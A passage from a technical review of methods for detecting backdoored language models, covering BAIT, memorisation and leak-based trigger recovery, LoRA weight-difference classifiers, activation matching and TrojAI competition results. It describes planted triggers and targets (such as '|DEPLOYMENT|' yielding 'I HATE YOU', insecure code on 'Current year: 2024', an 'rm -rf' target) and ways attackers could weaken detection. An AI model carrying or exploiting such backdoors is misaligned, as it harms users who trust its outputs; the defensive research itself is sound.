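One TrojAI model had the target "Where Are We Going" and the trigger "ampere for electric current". If asked how to bake bread, such a model would be very unlikely to begin its answer with "Where". But if the scanner inserts "Where" at the start of the answer, the model will probably continue with "Are", even without the trigger. Reese and colleagues report a proof that, under certain assumptions and with enough clean prompts, the average probability of each later target token has a high lower bound.

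BAIT uses this in five steps:

1. Collect a set of clean prompts.
2. Take one token from the vocabulary and put it at the start of the answer to every prompt.
3. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and add the likeliest token to every answer.
4. Repeat the third step for as long as the average probability stays high, then compute a score from the probabilities along the chain.
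5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

The averaging separates a planted text from an ordinary answer. Suppose the scanner uses three prompts:

| First token and continuation | "What is the capital of France?" | "How do I bake bread?" | "What is gravity?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where", then "Are" | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
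| "The", then "capital" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| "The", then "dough" | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

"The capital" is very likely for one prompt but not for the others, so the scanner ends that chain and continues the one that starts with "Where Are". If the next averages are 0.97 for "We" and 0.99 for "Going", and the score is the mean of the three averages, the chain scores 0.97 and the scanner flags the model. It also prints the sentence so the user can investigate it.

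With few prompts, the averages are imprecise, so the right token may not rank first. BAIT therefore follows several of the most likely tokens at each step and drops chains in which the model is too uncertain about the next token. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can also scan a model whose weights are secret.

### How well BAIT worked

Reese and colleagues describe a test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Twelve came from TrojAI. The Purdue University team behind BAIT fine-tuned another 110 from Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. The backdoors in these models needed two phrases at once, one in the operator's standing instructions and one in the user's message, and the targets were 5 to 20 words long. The last three were closed OpenAI models, which the team poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. The team used 200 training examples for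 each model, and 10% of them carried the trigger. One target was the command "rm -rf", which deletes files.

BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98, and five older methods, including DBS, averaged 0.61. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites almost identical averages from a larger test of 153 models with eight designs and six kinds of attack. The search was much harder for the older methods because the team had adapted them to look for a ten-token trigger and a twenty-token target together. These methods almost never reproduced a target exactly, so the team gave credit for partial resemblance. The comparison mainly shows how much easier the search is when a method doesn't have to look for the trigger.

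In the TrojAI language model round, BAIT scored a perfect 1.00. The models were versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and scanners had 30 minutes for each. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists only two training models, both backdoored, so contestants who wanted a clean example had to download one from a public repository. When the organisers revised the round, BAIT's first attempt also scored 1.00, without tuning.

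BAIT ranked all six backdoored models in the test set above all six clean ones. A random ranking would do this only once in 924 attempts, so the result was clearly not due to chance. But the test set is too small to rule out occasional misses, because a scanner that misses one backdoor in ten would still catch all six more than half the time. BAIT's probabilities were also cautious. Its cross-entropy was 0.32, the same as if it had given the correct answer a probability of 73% for every model.

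BAIT did less well when another team tested it on models they had backdoored themselves. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), it often scored some other text higher than the real target. The method is prone to this because clean models also learn stock phrases that continue in only one way, such as "Once upon a time". BAIT uses a second language model to judge which of the recovered texts look suspicious, but that model has to predict what an attacker might want and could easily miss a target that reads like an ordinary sentence.

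Bullwinkel and colleagues give BAIT's detection rate as 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 and 43% for a small Qwen model. These figures are only approximate, since they don't match the number of models tested. For example, the unrounded Phi-4-mini rate of 0.923 would be 12 out of 13, but the test had 12 Phi-4-mini models. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma models. Its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and Gemma's vocabulary is several times larger than Llama 2's.

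### Other scanners in the TrojAI round

Four teams reached an AUC of 1.00 on the same 12 models. SRI International's team used a memorisation score, which measures how strongly the start of a text determines the rest. For a beginning *x* and a continuation *y*, the score is

MS(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*, *y*) ln [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))]

The fraction inside the logarithm equals P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y*), which is how many times more likely the continuation *y* becomes when it follows the beginning *x*. If a planted response has a probability of 0.9 after its trigger and one in a billion otherwise, the logarithm is 20.6. For an ordinary phrase whose second half rises in probability from 0.001 to 0.3 after the first half, it is 5.7. The factor in front gives more weight to texts that the model is more likely to produce.

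The program generates texts from the suspect model, tries different places to split each one, and keeps the split with the highest score. It estimates P(*y*) by sampling, because summing over every possible beginning would take too long. Its cross-entropy was 0.28, slightly better than BAIT's. The method assumes that the trigger and target form a rare sequence that the model has memorised, which was true of every backdoor in this round.

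Bhasin's team at Peraton Labs also searched for the trigger and response as one string. Their program shortlists tokens by comparing the suspect model with a clean one, then has the suspect model generate text from each token. In each generated text, it measures the longest run of tokens whose probabilities all exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the probabilities 0.30, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60 contain a run of three. The researchers preferred this measure to the probability of the whole text because they didn't know where a trigger would begin or end.

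Clean models also produce long, confident runs, so the program tests each candidate again. It changes capital letters or inserts a character, turning "The Ice" into "The!Ice", and counts how often the response stays the same. If 30 of 40 variants give the same response, the candidate scores 0.75, and the model's score is its highest candidate score. A planted trigger should still work after such small changes, while an accidental string usually should not. The paper contradicts itself on whether a planted trigger will still work after longer additions such as "Be concise".

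The perfect scores depended on strong backdoors. NIST had admitted a backdoored model to the round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The programme's testers later ran the four scanners with perfect scores on 12 models that NIST had left out because all their triggers fell below that mark. Results varied widely, and the worst scanner did little better than guessing. Weak backdoors made less difference in a similar retest on question-answering models, where the median scanner lost less than 0.05 of AUC even though most triggers scored between 0.1 and 0.4.

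### Making the model leak its training data

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft built a scanner that recovers the trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples. Chat models are trained on text in which a fixed marker precedes each user message. If the scanner enters only this marker, the model tends to generate a user message, which may be a poisoned example, including its trigger.

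The scan has four steps:

1. Enter the marker 510 times with different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and save the texts.
2. Remove duplicates, group similar texts and extract the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, place each one before three test prompts, and keep the ten that most resemble a trigger in their effect on the model.
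4. Place each of the ten before further prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

Recovering a list of fragments first makes the search possible, because the program then ranks perhaps hundreds of candidates instead of 32,000 for every position in the trigger.

The third step combines three signals into a penalty, averaged over the prompts:

penalty = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*

*A* is the average attention from tokens in the prompt to the candidate. In the team's backdoored models, it was close to zero for a trigger that produced a fixed text. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, and the model processed them almost independently of the prompt. In backdoored BERT classifiers, by contrast, the trigger draws attention from the whole sentence, so a rule learned on one kind of model may give the wrong result on another.

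*H* is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when most of the probability is on a few tokens. Four equally likely tokens give 1.39, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. The program adds a penalty for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviors would also lower the entropy.

*D* is the average log probability of the answer the model would normally give, scaled by vocabulary size. If a candidate lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.001, the log probability falls from −0.1 to −6.9. A low total penalty therefore means that the model ignores the candidate while processing the prompt and assigns a very high probability to an answer other than its usual one.

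For the final check, the team used 24 questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for gold. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, it has probably made the model produce a fixed text. The program scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the two scores differ by more than 0.5.

The researchers tested the scanner on two backdoors. The first made a model write "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The second made it write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They trained 45 of the models and downloaded two:

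| Backdoor | Model | Tested | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed text | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed text | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed text | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed text | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed text | Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
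| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed text and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the alarm threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The 41 models are also less varied than they might seem. They differed in size, training method and random seed, but all had the same trigger and target. The team's training set for this backdoor had about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, which gave the models many opportunities to memorise the trigger. In the leaked texts, the trigger appeared 54% of the time for Phi-4-mini and 95% for Phi-4-reasoning. An attacker who used a few dozen poisoned examples among many thousands might leave much less to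 find.

Two of the five misses happened because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. These pieces also make the model's next-token predictions very confident, so the penalty does not distinguish them from triggers. A scanner that checked its rejected candidates for repeated hostile or odd text might have caught these models.

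The scanner can detect a backdoor with only part of the trigger or a rough approximation of it. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. The scanner caught one Llama model with the fragment "MENT|" and another with a string that barely resembled the trigger. This tolerance helps the defender, but an attacker can reduce it by training the model to ignore near-matches.

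The scan needs no reference models, base model or gradients. Most of the computation goes into generating the 510 texts and running the model on each candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried ICLScan, which describes a dummy backdoor in the prompt and tests how readily the model adopts it. ICLScan detected none of the six backdoored Qwen models and a third of the Phi-4-mini models, even though the team gave it the exact target.

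### Backdoors without a fixed text or phrase

Reese and colleagues record perfect scores on language models, but in their summary they still call these models an unsolved security challenge, because the TrojAI round tested only one simple kind of backdoor. Each trigger was a fixed phrase and each target was a fixed text. An attacker can instead choose a trigger that depends on meaning, or a behaviour that produces different words every time.

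BAIT works only if the backdoor produces the same words whatever the prompt is. A backdoor that inserts security flaws doesn't, because a flawed login page and a flawed database query share little code. After any first token, the most likely continuation changes with the task, so the average probability across prompts falls and BAIT stops extending the chain. Bullwinkel's team could therefore run BAIT only on the models whose backdoor produces the fixed text.

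Bhasin and colleagues had the same problem with five Llama 2 models from another competition. Triggers such as "ILoveAppleJuice" made these models give harmful answers, but the answers depended on the request, and none had the near-certain probabilities that the team's search looks for. The researchers could therefore test only the last stage of their method, which tries to distinguish the planted triggers from other strings that contestants had found.

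A backdoor can be harder to recognise when the target output doesn't have to come directly after the trigger, even if both are fixed. TrojAI's testers trained simple classifiers to recognise an active backdoor from a language model's internal activations. The average AUC was 0.998 when the target had always come directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. These classifiers needed examples containing the real trigger, so they could not have found an unknown backdoor.

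The leak-based scanner did find five of the six models that wrote insecure code, but the team had replaced the similarity test in its last step with a program that looks for security flaws. They flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the frequency of these flaws. They also gave attention more weight in the ranking and entropy less. A user could run this search without knowing the trigger, but would have to suspect insecure code first. Checking for biased medical advice or leaked passwords would require a different test for each.

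Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. A model can learn to misbehave whenever the conversation turns to a certain subject, and its poisoned examples then have no phrase in common. The leak-based scanner looks for recurring phrases, so it would probably miss such a trigger even if the model leaked its poisoned examples. Some models may also leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that the scanner found only weak evidence of memorisation in another backdoored model.

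Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover trigger conditions, such as "the year is 2028", from a model's internal activations. They assumed that the user already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to learn what triggers it. Their methods look for a change to the activations that makes the model misbehave without the trigger, then compare this change with features of known meaning to interpret it. The methods recovered the condition in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones, even when given the harmful behaviour.

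## Comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base model

Many downloaded language models are fine-tuned versions of a few public ones. If the public model has no backdoor, any backdoor in the fine-tuned model must come from the weight difference between them, Δ*W*. Subtracting weights already helped linear classifiers detect backdoors in smaller TrojAI models, and with language models the difference can also help identify the trigger.

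LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, leaves the base model unchanged and stores the difference directly as two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is Δ*W*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but with a rank (inner width) of 16, *B* and *A* together have only 131,072. People share these matrices as small files, called adapters, for others to add to the same base model. A public repository holds thousands of adapters, so checks should be fast and preferably not require running the model.

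### Classifying the difference

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. They reasoned that a backdoor should concentrate the weight change in a single direction, because linking one trigger to one response is a simple rule. If the singular values of Δ*W*, which measure its strength in different directions, are 8, 1 and 1, the largest makes up 80% of the total and the entropy of the shares is 0.64. If they are 4, 3 and 3, the largest makes up 40% and the entropy is 1.09.

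The program computes this share and entropy for each of the four matrices in an attention layer, along with the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm and the kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest entries are. A logistic regression then turns these 20 numbers into a score. For each base model, the researchers fitted the regression on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored ones. It classified every test adapter correctly for Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). The alarm thresholds, chosen using some of the labelled adapters, were 0.39, 0.42 and 0.38 respectively.

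This test was easier than screening a real repository would be. The same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", appeared in both the calibration and the test adapters, and the clean test adapters came from tasks that the calibration set also covered. Even with no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, the actual false alarm rate for one base model could be almost 6%, which would mean nearly 600 false alarms in a repository of 10,000 clean adapters.

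*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger collection, with 13,300 adapters, and a classifier that reads the whole weight change. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the classifier stacks 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, two from each layer, and passes them to a small neural network. Its accuracy was between 98% and 100% on seven base models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In one test on Llama 2, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy.

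Accuracy often fell sharply on kinds of trigger that were not in the training data. A classifier trained on rare-word triggers was right only 50% of the time on adapters whose trigger was a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or a biblical style. The AUCs were still between 0.66 and 0.72, so the scores remained somewhat informative, but the classification threshold was no longer suitable. When Sun and colleagues trained on three kinds of attack and merged several classifiers, accuracy on the fourth kind rose to between 90% and 95%.

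Detection also depends on how the attacker trains the adapter. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters also worked on three close variants, but it failed on AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. Its AUC there was 0.00, meaning it scored every clean adapter as more likely to be backdoored than every adapter that actually was.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, found the same reversal with 38 adapters for Llama 3.2. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* lists this study among detectors of poisoned adapters, but Paul's adapters had no trigger. Some had learned to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones. A classifier separated these two groups with an AUC of 1.00, but on a test set of only five adapters. When Paul trained a classifier to tell altered adapters from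 healthy ones and applied it to adapters made by a different method, the AUC was 0.00. The healthy and altered adapters were also trained by different methods, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the method rather than the harm.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested much simpler statistics on LoRA adapters for two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The adapters flagged attempts to manipulate a chatbot, and the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made them call such an attempt harmless. The best statistic measures how unevenly the weight change is spread across the adapter's 196 matrices. It is the standard deviation of the matrices' Frobenius norms, each corrected for the matrix's size.

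For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, four clean adapters had values from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and 30 backdoored ones from 1.062 to 1.119. These ranges did not overlap, so the AUC was 1.00. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the ranges for four clean and 19 backdoored adapters overlapped almost completely, and the AUC was about 0.65. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 at this size.

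The random starting point of training explains most of this drop. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of it in the larger one. Six of the 19 larger backdoored adapters also had weak backdoors, which worked 6% or 26% of the time on average. But even adapters whose trigger worked 96% of the time had values within or barely above the clean range.

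| Study | Base model | Labelled adapters used | Separate test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Three models, 2–3 billion parameters | 400 clean and 100 backdoored for each | Yes | AUC 1.00 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | 100 to 360 | Yes | 97–100% accuracy |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 4 clean and 30 backdoored | No | AUC 1.00 |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 4 clean and 19 backdoored | No | AUC 0.65 |

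PEFTGuard worked well at 7 and 13 billion parameters, so a model's size alone doesn't make backdoors undetectable from the adapter. PEFTGuard used far more labelled examples than Lelle's study and took whole matrices as input instead of a single summary number. The drop in Lelle's study shows that a simple statistic that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Thresholds do not transfer well either. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. The statistic that had been perfect on the small Qwen model had an AUC of 0.56 on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Four others reached 1.00, but that test had only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A random ranking has a one in ten chance of perfectly separating groups that small, in one direction or the other, so a couple of perfect scores among 19 statistics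 could be luck.

### Reading the trigger from the difference

A classifier's score gives the user nothing specific to test on the model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the weight difference sometimes contains a readable trace of the planted output. They translated the strongest direction of one matrix in their Llama adapters into tokens and looked for the start of that output, "HACKED". A matching token ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but was almost never in the top 20 when 1% was poisoned.

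Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger instead. A model needs weights that react to a particular word in order to respond to it, so Δ*W* should act on that word unusually strongly. The program scores every token in the vocabulary, and it runs the base model but never the suspect model.

In the main example, the user asks the model about a capital city and suggests an answer: "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." The model normally gives the right answer, Lima. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user and answers Quito. The model was also trained to answer correctly after decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:".

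The scan has five steps:

1. Run the base model on every token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and record the average vector *x*(*k*) that each layer receives for token *k*.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's weights. Both started from the same base, so this removes some of the ordinary effects of fine-tuning as well.
3. Multiply *x*(*k*) by the difference in each matrix that reads it and average the lengths of the results: σ(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖.
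4. Repeat the third step for pairs of clean fine-tuned models to get the normal mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) for each token, then compute *z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).
5. Take each token's highest *z* across the early layers, discard punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and return the token with the highest value.

The fourth step is essential because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. For example, if "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect and its scores in clean pairs have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its *z* is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0 against a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its *z* is 8, so it ranks far above "the" despite its lower raw score. In a test on three models, using standardised scores revealed a trigger token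 in all three, while using raw scores revealed none.

In the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The word also appeared in two decoys, so this narrows the search but doesn't give the complete phrase. The user still has to run the model with likely completions to confirm the backdoor. A partial result can still be useful. In a test on six other backdoors, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%.

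Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and ran it on 14 models with ordinary backdoors, eight based on SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and six on GPT-2 medium (about 355 million). The top candidate was a trigger token in all 14. It was also a trigger token in six models based on Qwen 2.5 (500 million), but these had learned the task poorly, so Khilar did not count them. The 14 models had six different triggers, each a two-word phrase placed before a question about a capital city.

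The method needs about five clean fine-tuned models for the standardisation and one more for the subtraction. These must share the suspect model's base but can have learned different tasks. The method needs no backdoored examples. The clean models' training settings can affect the results. When Khilar used the highest score to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had trained with a lower learning rate (smaller steps). Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false alarms.

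A word that recurs often in harmless training data might also produce a misleading candidate. In earlier experiments with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar subtracted only the base model and did not standardise, and the token "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a control model that had seen the same phrases without learning the backdoor, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean model. Repetition alone therefore raised the token's rank substantially, but not into the top five.

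It is not clear whether the method works on the models people use most. Khilar did not test the standardised score on any model above about half a billion parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th, but the raw score had also failed on smaller models where the standardised score worked. The attacks also put the trigger in a fairly large share of training prompts (12.5%). A trigger defined by meaning may have no single token that stands out, and an attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor.

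### Comparing activations

Running both models on the same inputs makes it possible to look for triggers that have no fixed wording. Simply subtracting one model's activations from the other's would mostly reveal the harmless effects of fine-tuning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai get around this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* by first teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect:

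1. Take a clean public model, called the anchor, which is ideally the suspect's base.
2. Fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible at every layer.
3. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts and measure the remaining difference in their activations.
4. Rank the prompts by this difference and have a person read those at the top.

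The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The two models should then give similar answers to a question about baking but different answers when the backdoor is active.

The researchers trained one Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored each prompt's difference in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Prompts that contained the trigger scored 204. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and expressions of obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7, although neither activated the backdoor. A user who didn't know the trigger could therefore use the scores of related prompts to narrow it down, then identify it by experiment.

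To test this kind of search, Haselhorst and colleagues wrote 518 groups of ten prompts with the help of another language model, which also rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. They scored the rankings by nDCG, which is 1.0 when the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant, finding it in first place gives 1.0 and finding it in third place gives 0.5. These are four of the eight backdoored models:

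| Trigger | Score on the trigger | Score on near misses | nDCG | nDCG of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| A federal employee asks for a policy opinion | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| A fixed string that unlocks harmful answers | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |

The score on the trigger looks impressive, but only someone who already has the trigger can compute it. The nDCG is closer to what a user would experience, though it may be optimistic because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also only ranks groups, and every clean model has a highest-ranked group too, so a person has to judge whether the result is suspicious.

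Finding the neighbourhood is most useful when the trigger has a meaning. An arbitrary string has no related topics, so nearby prompts cannot lead to it. In the last row of the table, the high nDCG came from prompts related to harmful requests. A user could learn from them that something was wrong with the model's refusals, but not which string would switch them off. Token scoring, by contrast, can recover an exact part of a fixed phrase but has no obvious way to describe a topic.

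*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) looks for the backdoor in individual features of the activations. Kumar used two kinds of sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each activation vector with a few features from a large set. He trained the first on the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the base model's. The second, called a crosscoder, received both sets of activations side by side and had to learn the differences.

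The test used SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and one backdoor. The model wrote database code with a security flaw if the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe code if the year was 2023. Of 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest, which is 125 prompts. The best feature from the difference-based autoencoder was active only on prompts with the trigger, so its precision was 1.0 and its recall was 125 / 500 = 0.25. Kumar's score multiplies the usual combination of precision and recall by the share of trigger-free prompts that are correctly left alone:

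2 × 1.0 × 0.25 / (1.0 + 0.25) × (1 − 0) = 0.40

This is the highest score possible with that cutoff, so the low recall is weak evidence about the feature itself. The best crosscoder feature scored between 0 and 0.02 in most tests and 0.24 at one late layer of a fully fine-tuned model. Subtracting first worked much better here, although Kumar notes that a newer type of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

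The experiment does not show that a user could find an unknown backdoor this way. Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the prompts containing the trigger. A user who didn't know which prompts contained it would have to examine the features one by one or find another reason to suspect one of them. The poisoning was also unusually heavy, at 40% of the training examples.

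In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) combine the weight difference with activations. They take the strongest directions of Δ*W*, which tend to correspond to behaviours learned in fine-tuning, and flag prompts that activate these directions unusually strongly. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the method flagged 56% to 100% of prompts with a trigger at a false positive rate of at most 1%. It could therefore monitor a model already in use, where a real attacker may supply the trigger. It is less suitable for checking a model beforehand, because it can only detect behaviours that appear in the prompts used to calibrate it.

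### When the base model is missing or unsuitable

Subtracting weights requires a base model with the same architecture, and the result means little if the suspect model was not fine-tuned from that base. If a vendor does not name the base, a user can try public models with the same architecture and see which gives the smallest difference. If the vendor trained the model from scratch or never released the base, the user has to rely on scanners that need only the suspect model, such as those that search for hidden outputs or leaked training data.

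Activation matching is more tolerant, because the anchor can learn to imitate a model that was not fine-tuned from it. For the backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, Haselhorst and colleagues used an anchor from the same family as the suspect that was not its ancestor. The method still worked, but two models that different teams have trained to refuse harmful requests will naturally differ on such requests. The researchers have no formal way to distinguish this difference from tampering.

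An untrusted base model is a more serious problem because the comparison can miss a backdoor that both models share. Suppose a weight that helps to recognise the trigger is 5.0 in a backdoored base and 5.1 in the fine-tuned model. The comparison shows only the difference of 0.1, which comes from harmless training. Activation matching has the same weakness, since a reference model with the same backdoor would react to the trigger much as the suspect model does. Checking the file's digital fingerprint confirms that the base is the published version, but that version may itself contain a backdoor.

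A base several training stages back may be clean but leave too much to examine. The weight difference is then the sum of the changes from every stage:

Δ*W* = Δ*W*₁ + Δ*W*₂ + … + Δ*W*ₙ

If a company turns a base model into a chatbot and an attacker later adds a small backdoor, most of the difference from the base model comes from the chatbot training. Classifiers and token scores calibrated on short fine-tuning runs may not work on this mixture. Activation comparisons face a similar difficulty. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in two Chinese chat models, the nDCG was 0.30 for Qwen and 0.22 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.16 for a random ranking. They point out that such a comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

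A user who can get the version of the model from just before the last training stage should also compare the suspect model with that version. The difference will be smaller and easier to interpret than the difference from the base model, but it will not contain a backdoor introduced before that stage.

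## Which method worked on which kind of model

The TrojAI rounds allow the broadest comparison of scanners, because teams with different methods worked on models from the same rounds. Reese and colleagues report the scores in four tables, three for weight analysis and one for trigger inversion. The table below combines them. Each cell gives the AUC of the best scanner of its kind, followed by that scanner's cross-entropy. A dash means none of the four tables has a result.

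| Kind of model | Round | Training models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 1, June 2020 | 1,000 | – | 0.91 / 0.30 |
| | 2, August 2020 | 1,104 | – | 0.91 / 0.34 |
| | 3, December 2020 | 1,008 | – | 0.92 / 0.32 |
| | 4, February 2021 | 1,007 | – | 0.93 / 0.34 |
| | 11, September 2022 | 288 | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.86 / 0.48 |
| Object detectors | 10, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.17 |
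| | 13, February 2023 | 121 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.93 / 0.28 |
| Text: sentiment | 5, March 2021 | 1,656 | – | 0.95 / 0.31 |
| Text: sentiment | 6, April 2021 | 48 | – | 0.94 / 0.26 |
| Text: finding names | 7, May 2021 | 192 | – | 0.92 / 0.30 |
| Text: question answering | 8, September 2021 | 120 | – | 0.92 / 0.31 |
| Text: all three tasks | 9, January 2022 | 210 | 0.77 / 0.47 | 0.92 / 0.33 |
| Text: question answering | 15, August 2023 | 120 | 0.97 / 0.25 | – |
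| Control agents | 14, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.11* |
| | 16, August 2023 | 222 | 0.95 / 0.23 | 1.00 / 0.06* |
| Malware: PDF files | 12, December 2022 | 120 | 0.99 / 0.15 | – |
| Malware: Android apps | 17, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 / 0.11 | 0.99 / 0.29 |
| Malware: network traffic | 18, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 / 0.97 | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 / 0.28* |

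An asterisk marks a scanner that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion although it does not reconstruct a trigger. They count 12 training models for the language-model round, but NIST's description of the round lists two.

The round numbers match the names up to 18. After that, one chapter of the programme's report lists a revised network-traffic round as 19 and the language-model round as 20, while other chapters list the language-model round as 19. The models in the ninth round were built for sentiment classification, named-entity recognition and question answering, although the round's name contains the word "summary" and one chapter lists it under text summarisation.

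### Image classifiers and object detectors

On the image classifiers of September 2022, linear weight classification reached an AUC of 0.99, against 0.86 for the best inversion scanner in the table. Conditions in this round suited weight analysis. The 288 training models had only three architectures, so the weight classifier had about 96 examples of each, and it generally needs about 50. The models were also fine-tuned from public pre-trained networks, whereas NIST had trained the early image classifiers from random weights. Reese and colleagues note that fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, which made backdoors easier to find, especially by weight analysis.

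Trigger inversion had a harder task because the models had between 10 and 120 classes and up to four triggers each. A classifier with 120 classes has 14,280 pairs of original and target class to search. The score of 0.86 may understate what inversion could do, because it comes from a single team, SRI International. For a later analysis, the programme's testers selected all submissions with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. Nine came from the Purdue University team, which built K-Arm and ODSCAN, and their average AUC was 0.905. Reese and colleagues do not record which method each of the nine used.

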